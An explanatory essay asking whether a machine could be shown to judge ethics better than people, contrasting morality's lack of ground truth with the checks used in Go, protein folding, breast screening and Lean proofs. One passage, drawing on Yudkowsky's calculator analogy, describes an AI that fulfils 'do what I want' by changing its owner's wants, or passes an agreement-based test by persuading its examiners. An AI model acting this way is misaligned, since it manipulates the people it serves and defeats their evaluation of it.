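# Can a Machine Be Shown to Be Better Than People at Ethics? Moral Judgment Without Ground Truth, Compared With Games and Science

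## What counts as proof that a machine judges better than people?

Moral judgment means deciding what is right or wrong, fair or unfair. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, now do a version of this when someone asks them whether to report a colleague or how to split an inheritance. Some people want these systems to become better at moral judgment than humans. Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, argue that safety requires it, because people do terrible things to each other and to other sentient creatures, and a very intelligent machine that did no better would amplify the worst of human conduct. Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". There is no obvious way to tell whether a developer has achieved either aim.

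The rules of a game determine who wins, so a machine can be shown to play better than people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. One win doesn't prove that a particular move was good, since a strong player can win despite a poor move. But when a program keeps winning with moves that experts dislike, the experts have to revise their opinion of those moves.

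No later result can prove a strange moral verdict right. Suppose a machine concludes that parents may sometimes hit their children, contrary to what is now a common view in the West. Researchers could follow the children for decades and measure their health, schooling and relations with their parents. The findings would matter a great deal, but they wouldn't settle the question, because someone would still have to judge which effects count, how much they count, and whether a parent may hit a child at all, whatever the effects.

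Suppose a weather forecaster says on Monday that there is a 70 percent chance of rain on Tuesday. *Ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, reached in a way that does not depend on the judge being tested. Here, it is whether it rained on Tuesday. An *independent check* is a way to find out whether a judgment was right without relying on the same kind of judgment. A rain gauge is one, because it collects water and involves no forecasting. The forecaster's *track record* is the list of her past answers alongside the results. If it rained on about 70 percent of the several hundred days to which she gave a 70 percent chance, even someone who knows nothing about air pressure can see that she is good at her job.

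The fourth term is *substitute*, a measure used in place of ground truth when that is unavailable. Suppose the forecaster works in a country with no gauges and no windows. Her employer could still ask senior forecasters whether her reasoning looked sound. Their answers would have some value, but that value would depend entirely on their own skill, which nobody could check.

Chess, the prediction of protein structures and much of medical diagnosis are *checkable fields*, in which a result, a measurement or a proof can confirm an answer. Ethics seems to lack such checks, like the country without windows in the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument about moral experts. Moral philosophers also have no body of settled answers against which to test a newcomer. A writer on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) holds that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for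 millennia and that the discipline will never coalesce around a "pile of truths". That goes too far if it covers particular verdicts as well as theories, since philosophers who disagree about whether only consequences matter mostly agree that slavery was wrong. But the claim is stronger for hard moral questions, and a test of whether a machine judges better than people needs answers to those.

### The three jobs of a result

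A win at Go does several things at once, and it is easy to miss that they are separate.

A game-playing program can learn from the results of its own games by shifting toward the kind of play that won. No human opinion about good play enters that training signal, so the program can surpass every human player. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks explains that this is possible because, for a chess player who wants to win, calling a move good means only that it raises the chance of winning. The word "good" in its general moral use has no such translation. Whatever one puts in its place, such as keeping promises or satisfying people's preferences, one can still sensibly ask whether that would be good in the case at hand. A developer can train a machine to predict human moral judgments, but Sparks objects that it would then copy the judgments of imperfect people at one time and place. The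 objection is perhaps too strong as a forecast, because students do sometimes outgrow flawed teachers by noticing where the teachers contradict themselves. But it is right about the training signal, because when the people supplying the judgments all share a mistake, the training marks the correct answer as an error.

Game results also let developers measure a system. They can count wins, compare this month's version with last month's, and say how much stronger one player is than another. In philosophy, other philosophers usually have to judge the work. An *AI philosophy competition* with a deadline of 31 October 2026 asks entrants for AI-produced essays and a report on the method behind each, and a committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will pick the winners. The committee can very likely tell a good essay from a bad one, but it would find it harder to judge an essay whose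 argument was better than any of its members could recognise.

A game's result also convinces outsiders, since people who don't understand Go can still read a score of four to one. But to see that a machine's moral verdict is better than their own, people have to assess it with the same moral judgment that the machine supposedly exceeds.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that the biggest obstacle to getting good philosophy out of AI is that nobody can generally verify answers to philosophical questions, which leaves it unclear how a machine would come to know them. The essay still gives reasons to think AI could be good at philosophy, without claiming a guarantee. If that is correct, a machine might come to judge better than people even though nobody, including its makers, could prove it. The lack of proof would then be little evidence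 that the machine was no better than people, but it would be a strong reason not to defer to it.

### Competence and superiority

Much of the reported evidence that a machine is good at ethics bears on *competence*, meaning that the machine judges about as well as a decent and thoughtful human. *Superiority* is the stronger claim that the machine is right where even the best humans are wrong. The two claims need different evidence, as some arithmetic shows.

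Take 1,000 moral questions with yes-or-no answers, and suppose for the moment that each has a correct answer. A machine and a panel of the wisest available people answer all of them. They agree on 940 and differ on 60. On the 940 they are right together or wrong together, so those questions cannot separate them. The whole difference lies in the 60. If the machine is right in *a* of them and the panel in *b*, then the machine's accuracy exceeds the panel's by

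$$\frac{a-b}{1000}$$

With *a* = 40 and *b* = 20, the machine is better by two percentage points. If the numbers are swapped, it is worse by two points, but the rate of agreement is still 94 percent. High agreement is decent evidence of competence, at least if one trusts the panel, but it is not evidence of superiority, because a better machine and a worse one can have the same rate.

In a field where answers can be checked, someone would now look up the 60 answers. In ethics, the only people to consult are the panel, which has already given its opinion, or other people much like the panel. The machine can be better than the panel only if it disagrees with the panel on some questions, but the panel will see each disagreement as a mistake by the machine.

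Two or three generations ago, most people in Western countries thought it acceptable to hit children. Nearly any panel in 1960 would have marked down a machine that condemned the practice, though many people now would say the machine was ahead of its time. A machine that defends the practice today might have spotted an overcorrection or might be plainly wrong, and its disagreement with current opinion would look the same in either case.

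### What a better moral judge would be better at

The arithmetic assumed that moral questions have correct answers. Philosophers disagree about whether they do and what makes an answer correct, and the meaning of "better" depends on which position one takes.

*Moral realism*, in its strong form, is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more loosely, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them succeed. For a realist, a better moral judge gets more of the facts right, much as a better astronomer does. Realists trace many moral disagreements to disputes about ordinary facts, or to the distorting effects of emotion and interest. A machine might know more than any human and have no stake in the outcome, though it might also pick up the distortions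 from the text it learned from. Realism makes the idea of superhuman moral judgment intelligible, since all of humanity could be wrong about facts that do not depend on human thinking. But for the same reason, it does not guarantee that anyone can know those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes this as a tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting a guarantee that people can know them.

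Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed something in between, the *fixed-computation view*, which holds that moral words refer to one fixed standard set by human values. His *The Meaning of Right* (2008) treats "right" as standing for a very long question that runs roughly: did everyone survive, are people happy, do they control their own lives, and so on, together with whatever arguments would change one's mind if one heard them. People use this question without being able to inspect it or write it out in full, and their present values only approximate its answers. Because the standard is fixed, it doesn't change when a person's desires do. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill, killing would still not be right.

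Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) compares two calculators. One calculates 2 + 3. The other calculates what it will display when someone presses those keys, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks that people asking moral questions resemble the first calculator, and that an AI built to "do what I want" resembles the second, since it could satisfy the instruction by changing what its owner wants. Similarly, if a machine is scored by whether its examiners agree with it, and it can persuade them to agree, it can pass the test whatever its verdicts are.

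For Yudkowsky, a better moral judge is better at working out what the standard implies. People sometimes do this themselves. Yudkowsky's *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (2008) describes someone who watches a slave being whipped, thinks nothing of it, and concludes that it is wrong only after going home and imagining being the slave. A machine might do this faster and take it further. The view has two weak points. First, it is unclear whose standard applies. Commenting on the calculator post, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how to identify the question that a given person's "should" refers to, and whether it changes when the person's preferences do. He also classed the view as anti-realism. Yudkowsky expects human standards to overlap a good deal, but expects no overlap with every possible mind. Second, Yudkowsky says the theory cannot settle moral debates for anyone who has not already built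 an AI that reliably does what is right. Correct answers exist on this view, but no one has a set of them to check the machine against.

*Anti-realism* here means the family of positions on which there are no moral facts for a judge to get right beyond people's attitudes. The encyclopedia's entry on it lists three branches, including noncognitivism and error theory. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments do not aim at truth. For A.J. Ayer, saying "stealing money is wrong" is like saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists hold that moral judgments aim at truth but always fail, as an atheist thinks religious claims do. On either view, a machine cannot be better than people at finding moral truth, but it can be better informed, more consistent and less swayed by self-interest. Whether that amounts to judging better depends on what the person asking cares about.

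Non-objectivists, the remaining branch, accept moral facts that depend on people, and the entry compares these facts to the price of a diamond. A diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone believes, but it would be worth more than $1,000 if everyone thought it was. People can still be experts on prices, and there might be experts on moral facts of this kind too. How much more such an expert could know than everyone else depends on which attitudes determine the facts. If they are the attitudes people have today, a machine can do little more than report them accurately. If they are the attitudes people would have after reflection, people can be wrong about what their own would be, and a machine could know them better than they do.

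If a machine judged eating meat to be a grave wrong and most people still disagreed, a realist could regard the verdict as a possible discovery, and Yudkowsky could regard it as the result of a calculation that people had not finished. Many anti-realists would want to know whose attitudes the verdict was meant to describe. Evidence that satisfies one of them may not satisfy another, which makes convincing outsiders even harder.

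The idea of *reflective equilibrium* recurs in nearly every proposal for getting round this problem. It is the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, and also that one should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, has to give up or amend one of the two beliefs. The philosopher John Rawls introduced this method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A related term, *reflective judgment*, means what a person would judge after more information, time, argument and discussion, whether or not all their views end up fitting together.

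### The proposed substitutes

People who think a machine can be shown to be better than people at ethics have proposed several substitutes for ground truth. The most familiar is agreement with moral philosophers or professional ethicists. Another is to score the machine's reasoning instead of its verdict, for instance against a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Some take the direction in which moral views have converged over time as a sign of which views are true. Others would test whether a machine can predict the judgments people will reach after reflection. A less direct approach is to show that a machine reasons better than people in fields where someone can check the answers, and then argue that the skill carries over to ethics.

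## How was machine superiority shown in chess, protein folding and diagnosis?

### Chess and Go

Chess players could measure strength long before any program could beat them. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how their games will go. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player's expected score in a game is

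$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{\,\text{gap}/400}}$$

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Between equals the gap is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. For a player 400 points stronger than her opponent, the gap is −400 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For a player 800 points stronger it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

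The system then corrects each player's rating after every game by multiplying the difference between her actual and expected scores by a constant and adding the result to her rating. With a constant of 20, a player facing someone rated 400 points lower gains about 2 points for a win and drops about 18 for a loss. A player whose rating is too high therefore scores lower than expected, and her rating falls. Because ratings depend only on results, the scale can extend past the best human player.

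Short matches, even famous ones, give limited evidence that a machine is better than people. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, which by Elo's formula is the expected score for a player rated about 60 points higher. AlphaGo won four of its five Go games against Lee Sedol, but a player has about a 19 percent chance of winning at least four games out of five against an equally strong opponent. More convincing evidence came between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, when an improved version of AlphaGo, playing online under the name Master, won 60 games in a row against professionals. A player rated 400 points above the opponents would do this about 0.3 percent of the time, and a player rated 800 points above them about 55 percent of the time.

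The move in the Lee match that commentators took for a mistake was the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players generally avoided this because it lets the opponent collect territory along the fourth line. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and it estimated the chance that a human would choose the move at about one in 10,000. But it had also played a huge number of games against itself, and it chose the move anyway.

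Lee's only win, in game four, followed a move that commentators admired at once, but later analysis with stronger programs suggests that AlphaGo had a good reply and missed it. One win is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a single move. Repeated trials can measure how much a move raises the chance of winning. Players can start from the position after move 37 and play it out hundreds of times, do the same after the customary move, and compare the wins. In December 2017 DeepMind released a teaching tool that gave Master's estimated winning chances for 6,000 openings drawn from 230,000 human games. The commentators' first reaction to move 37 had also been an estimate of winning chances, but a less accurate one. Anyone can check Master's estimates by trying the recommended moves against strong opponents and counting the results. Professionals tried them, and some moves that teachers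 used to discourage, such as invading a corner very early, became common.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which laboratories find through slow experiments such as X-ray crystallography. Because protein folding has no opponent to beat, researchers compete at predicting these shapes. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well they can do this from the chain alone.

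The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are still working out or have not yet published. They release only each protein's amino acid sequence, and more than 100 research groups send in predictions. No group, organiser or assessor knows the real structures at that point, so nobody can adjust a prediction to fit them. When the experimental structure is ready, the assessors lay each prediction over it and measure how far apart the two are.

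Their main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Each *P* is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. For a protein of 100 amino acids, a prediction that puts 60 within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 90 within 4 and 98 within 8 scores 82. Using four thresholds keeps one badly placed loop from ruining the score of an otherwise good prediction.

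DeepMind's program AlphaFold came first in the 2018 contest and did especially well on the hardest targets. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median score of 92.4 over all targets. Its median on the hardest group was 87, compared with about 40 for the best entry in 2016. Researchers treat a score of around 90 as comparable to an experiment, because two laboratories that measure the same protein also get slightly different shapes. Above that level the contest can't reliably rank predictions, since a small mismatch with the measured shape may be an error in the measurement.

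Some experimenters could also test AlphaFold on data they had failed to interpret. Andrei Lupas, a structural biologist in Tübingen, had spent about ten years trying to work out one protein's structure from X-ray measurements. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, his team did it in half an hour. A badly wrong prediction would not have helped, because it would not have fitted the measurements.

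DeepMind did not enter CASP in 2022. Most of the leading groups that year built on AlphaFold 2, and the largest gains were in predicting complexes of several proteins. By 2024, predicting the structure of a single protein chain was close to routine, but RNA molecules and some complexes, such as antibodies bound to their targets, remained much harder. The human competitors in CASP were research groups with their own software, not people guessing by eye, so "better than people" in this field means better than the best methods people had built.

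### Diagnosis

In medicine, a biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, and a few years of follow-up can show whether a scan that looked clear missed a disease. For many images no such result exists, so researchers ask a panel of specialists to label them and treat those labels as the correct answers.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening used results from patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious spots and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to the AI group or to standard reading.

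The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to catch and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio between the rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was at most 20 percent worse, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit. Because the interval runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, the trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

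The result for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was clearer, at 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. With AI support, screening did not catch another 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women, and dividing 6.4 by the sum of 6.4 and 1.55 gives the sensitivity of 80.5 percent. The same calculation for the other group gives about 74 percent.

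Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers that screening found, and only a little from the fall in interval cancers. Some small tumours would never have harmed the woman, and a program that finds more of them raises its sensitivity without helping anyone. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive. That is reasonable, but a biopsy can show only that a tumour is cancer, not what it would have done if nobody had found it.

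MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with AI support do at least as well as two radiologists without it, with 44 percent less reading. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test software against doctors. Comparisons between radiologists and software working alone have had mixed results. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists on nine sets of images assembled for earlier reading studies. But when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made on consecutive patients in real screening programmes, the two performed about equally. Reading studies usually contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and radiologists may read differently when their decisions don't affect a patient's care.

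In 2016 Google researchers reported in *JAMA* on a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors don't biopsy the retina to diagnose this disease, so the researchers used the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer for each photograph. On a set of nearly 10,000 photographs, the system, tuned to miss few cases, flagged 97.5 percent of the cases the panel judged serious enough to refer and cleared 93.4 percent of the other photographs.

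A score like this can show that a system is better than an individual doctor. If seven doctors are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 99.7 percent of the time, and a system that agrees with the majority on 97 percent of photographs will be more accurate than any one of them. But doctors who trained on the same textbooks may overlook the same faint signs, and a vote does not remove a mistake that most of the voters share. The score also cannot show that the system is better than the panel, which is in the same position as the panel of wise people judging a moral machine. Showing that the panel was wrong would take other evidence, such as a three-dimensional scan of the eye or the patient's sight five years later.

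Breast cancer screening suggests how much a panel can miss. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied the screening images of 119 women in Switzerland whose cancers were found after a clear screening result. Radiologists who re-examined the images found visible signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. If their opinion had been the standard, a program that flagged any of those 82 images would have been marked wrong, although all the women were later diagnosed with cancer. Some of the tumours had probably not started growing at the time of the screening, so a flag could also have been luck.

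Knowing where a tumour was later found helps in judging a diagnostic system. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers together, and the researchers compared an AI system's markings with the place where each cancer was later found. The system had marked the right spot in 16 cases and the wrong one in 11. A panel that judged only whether an image looked suspicious might have credited the system with some of those 11.

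### Proofs by machine

One reason philosophers compare mathematics with ethics is that mathematics has no opponents or patients. For most of history, mathematicians checked one another's proofs by following the reasoning. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer do the checking. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument as code, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. To prove that the square of an even number is even, one writes the number as 2*k*, its square as 4*k*², and that as 2 × 2*k*². The kernel accepts each line because a rule allows it. If the author drops a minus sign in a longer proof, the next line no longer follows and the kernel rejects it.

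Checking the steps of a proof takes only patience and accuracy, even when finding them takes great talent, so a simple program can confirm a proof that no living mathematician could have found.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code in place of a conventional proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said a conventional proof would be far too long for any human to check. A day later the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly,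 the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's, and several separate checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independently written kernel found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems.

The kernel can check Claude's work even though both are programs, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Claude is a statistical model, while the kernel applies fixed rules of logic. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one would probably not appear in the others.

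People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. But Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that an AI system can change a proof's meaning when translating it from English into Lean. His main example is a result that OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He says that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If he is right, the theorem in the code could still be true, but the Lean check would not support the written argument. This objection does not apply to the Riemann proof, which had no written version.

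Results without a Lean proof are less certain. All ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, had one. In October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of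 the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Mathematicians have to rely on expert readers again for these results, and the experts are slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. He expects the community to take time to accept the results.

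A fully checked proof does not by itself show that a machine is better than mathematicians. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well, and he is right, because nobody can compare a machine's success rate with people's without knowing what it tried. The kernel doesn't test originality either. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

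The Riemann proof was also a joint effort, since Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that draft is correct, a person will have solved the problem too. Even so, the hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years, and Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. That is good evidence that the machine did something an expert working alone could not have done, at least not soon.

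### What the checks have in common

The four fields confirm answers in very different ways, but in their best cases the check is independent of the judge, as a rain gauge is independent of the forecaster. The retina panel was not independent in this way, because its members used the same skill as the system. Its labels could therefore support a claim about individual doctors but nothing stronger.

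*Speed* also matters, because a quick check can be repeated many times, and it takes many results to tell skill from luck. Master's 60 wins took a week. A project called CAMEO runs weekly blind tests of protein prediction on structures that are about to become public. Lean's checkers processed 17 million lines in about a day, while people are still working through Masullo's 900 pages. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Even with more than 100,000 participants, the trial could not establish whether 82 interval cancers instead of 93 was a real improvement.

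The checks also give *clear verdicts* because the questions are narrow. The rules determine who won, the kernel accepts or rejects a proof, and two assessors comparing the same two protein structures will calculate the same distance score. In the same way, it is clear whether a woman had an interval cancer. It is much less clear whether it was worth finding a tumour that might never have grown, and the trial's sensitivity figures count that tumour as a success either way.

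Finally, the checks are *unaffected by persuasion*. The commentators' doubts about move 37 had no effect on the score, and a defence of the move would have had none either. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the people who checked the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an inert export of it, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Doctors on a panel, however, can change their labels after hearing a good argument, or a bad one that sounds good.

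## Does ethics have any independent check?

Chess results, X-ray measurements and proof checkers can contradict a judge's verdict without depending on the judge's own skill. The closest thing to a measurement in ethics is probably seeing something and immediately recognising that it is wrong. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman asked whether such an experience is evidence of anything beyond the person who has it.

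### The case that it has none

Harman imagines a passer-by who sees hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it, and who thinks that this is wrong. He compares her with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a sealed box in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks that a proton has gone by. Both rely on what they already believe. The physicist needs some theory of atoms to see the trail as a proton's, and the passer-by needs some views about animals and pain to see the act as wrong.

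Harman argues that the two thoughts need different kinds of explanation. We have to suppose there was a proton to explain why the physicist thought of one, because otherwise there would probably have been no trail. But we can explain why the passer-by thought "that's wrong" by supposing only that the cat was burning and that she grew up among people who hate cruelty. She would have had the same thought even if there were no moral facts. Harman writes that in science "theory is tested against the world", and he finds no equivalent test in ethics.

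Course notes from Pomona College support him with a letter of about 1645 from the English Civil War. In it, an officer in a besieged town describes tying lit matches to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and driving them at the enemy's lines, which he calls "recreation". The notes concede that he may have enjoyed the enemy's panic more than the animals' pain. Still, people with another upbringing apparently saw much the same thing as Harman's passer-by and saw nothing wrong with it.

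The same notes describe how an experiment led Ernest Rutherford to give up his picture of the atom. He expected alpha particles, which are small and fast, to pass almost straight through thin metal, but a student in his laboratory found that a few of them bounced back. Rutherford said it was as if an artillery shell had bounced off tissue paper. Moral experience surprises people too. Someone who has always thought hunting harmless may feel sick at her first kill and give it up. But she might feel just as sick watching a surgeon operate, so she can't tell from the feeling alone whether she has learned something about hunting or is only squeamish.

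W. V. Quine, an American logician, reached a similar verdict by thinking about predictions. Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, argued that people can compare a scientific prediction with what nature then does, whatever the forecaster hoped. With a moral code, they can watch someone act on it, but to find out whether the act was right they have to apply moral standards, which are the very things they wanted to test. That is why he called ethics "methodologically infirm" beside science, a phrase that *Quine on Ethics* (1998) connects to his view that moral judgments are not true or false in the way scientific claims are. Feleppa (2001), in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, explains the infirmity by the lack of moral observation sentences, meaning sentences like "it's raining" that people on the spot can settle by looking. Without them, a moral dispute has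 no "empirical checkpoints". (Bernard Williams drew a related contrast between what would explain agreement in science and what would explain it in ethics.)

In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins made the same kind of argument about intuitions, the immediate judgments about cases that moral philosophers use as data. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, a sceptic could reasonably suspect the lenses, but could also check them by pointing the telescope at a distant building and then walking over to look. Calibration like this requires an independent way to observe what the instrument measures. To calibrate intuitions about fairness, one would need a way to learn what is fair without using them. Cummins thought this left intuitions useless, since anyone who had such a method could use it instead.

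In 1610 nobody could walk to the Moon, but people could check what a telescope showed of a distant building by walking over to it, and this gave them some reason to trust the telescope on the Moon. Similarly, if people could answer even a small set of moral questions without relying on the judge being tested, testers could calibrate her on those and then have some confidence in her on the rest. But even that small set seems to be missing. Although nearly everyone agrees that slavery was wrong, their agreement isn't an independent check of the kind people had when they walked over to the building.

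### McGrath's puzzle

Sarah McGrath turned these worries into a problem about experts. If a driver turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction, nobody thinks it odd. But suppose a man has considered all the facts about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat. He becomes a vegetarian anyway, and when people ask why, he says that his wife told him it was immoral. Most people find that odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out McGrath's puzzle as an argument against moral realism:

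1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, there should be nothing suspicious about deferring to them.
3. Deferring to someone on a moral question does seem suspicious.
4. Therefore, moral realism is false.

The argument concerns only *pure* deference, where the expert has better moral judgment but doesn't know more facts or think more clearly. According to the paper, the problem affects realists and anyone else who thinks a moral question has the same answer whoever asks it.

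McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, calls the puzzle formidable and does not claim to have solved it, but she is not trying to refute realism. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, she says that she started from the belief that moral questions have correct answers, and that the difficulty is in finding out who knows them. People can check a weather app by going outside, and they can judge a cobbler by whether his shoes last, even if they know nothing about leather. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, disagree on many moral questions, and people have to use their own moral judgment to decide which of the two is more reliable. If that is right, premise 2 is false. There could be moral experts, but it would still be unwise to defer to them, because nobody could identify them.

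McGrath's standard for an independent check is fairly lenient. As Cosker-Rowland (2019) reconstructs it in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, something counts as an independent check if there is no significant controversy about whether it is one. A test made up of moral truths that everybody accepts might then qualify. It would usefully catch a judge who approves of torture for fun, but it would leave out the very questions on which a machine might be better than people.

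Cosker-Rowland also discusses a case in which one person was right and many experts were wrong. In 1990 Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle in *Parade* magazine. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Vos Savant said the contestant should then switch doors. Professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say she was wrong. She was right, because the first pick wins one time in three and switching wins the other two. The dispute died down only after she and the magazine collected the results of about 1,000 experiments in schools.

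The philosophers Jason Decker and Daniel Groll use this case against McGrath. They argue that vos Savant surely knew the answer before any school had tried the experiment, so a person can know something that a crowd of apparent equals denies, even without an independent check. Cosker-Rowland thinks that knowledge can survive this kind of disagreement when, for instance, the critics have left an argument unanswered, but that nothing like this helps with disputed moral questions. I would not rely heavily on either side here, because the facts that matter for a machine are undisputed. Her argument was just as good before the experiments as after them, but many of her critics needed the experiments to be convinced. A machine with a correct but unpopular moral verdict would be in the position vos Savant was in in 1990, except that no experiment could show its critics that it was right.

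*Moral Lottery* (2011) suggests how people might judge an unfamiliar mind. If explorers met an alien species and wondered whether its moral beliefs were reliable, they could look at its concrete judgments and practices. If the aliens seemed sympathetic and altruistic, the explorers could be reasonably confident that the aliens were on the right track. This is sensible advice, and people already judge machines in much the same way. But the explorers would be using human standards, so if the aliens had also noticed some wrong that humans commit every day, the explorers would probably count that against them.

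### Do other fields do any better?

One reply is that no field has an independent check. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, points out that physicists test theories about the physical world against observations of it, and that historians and biologists are no better off. If this circularity does not rule out knowledge of physics, then testing some moral convictions against others should not by itself rule out moral knowledge.

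This is a good reply to the claim that moral knowledge is impossible, but it is less useful for comparing two judges. The circle of justification in physics includes observations that people can make without knowing the theory being tested, so they can catch its mistakes, as anyone with a rain gauge can catch a forecaster's. In ethics, people can check quick reactions against slow reasoning from principles, and they sometimes correct one with the other. But the same upbringing shaped both, so both may contain the same mistakes, like the judgments of doctors who trained on the same textbook.

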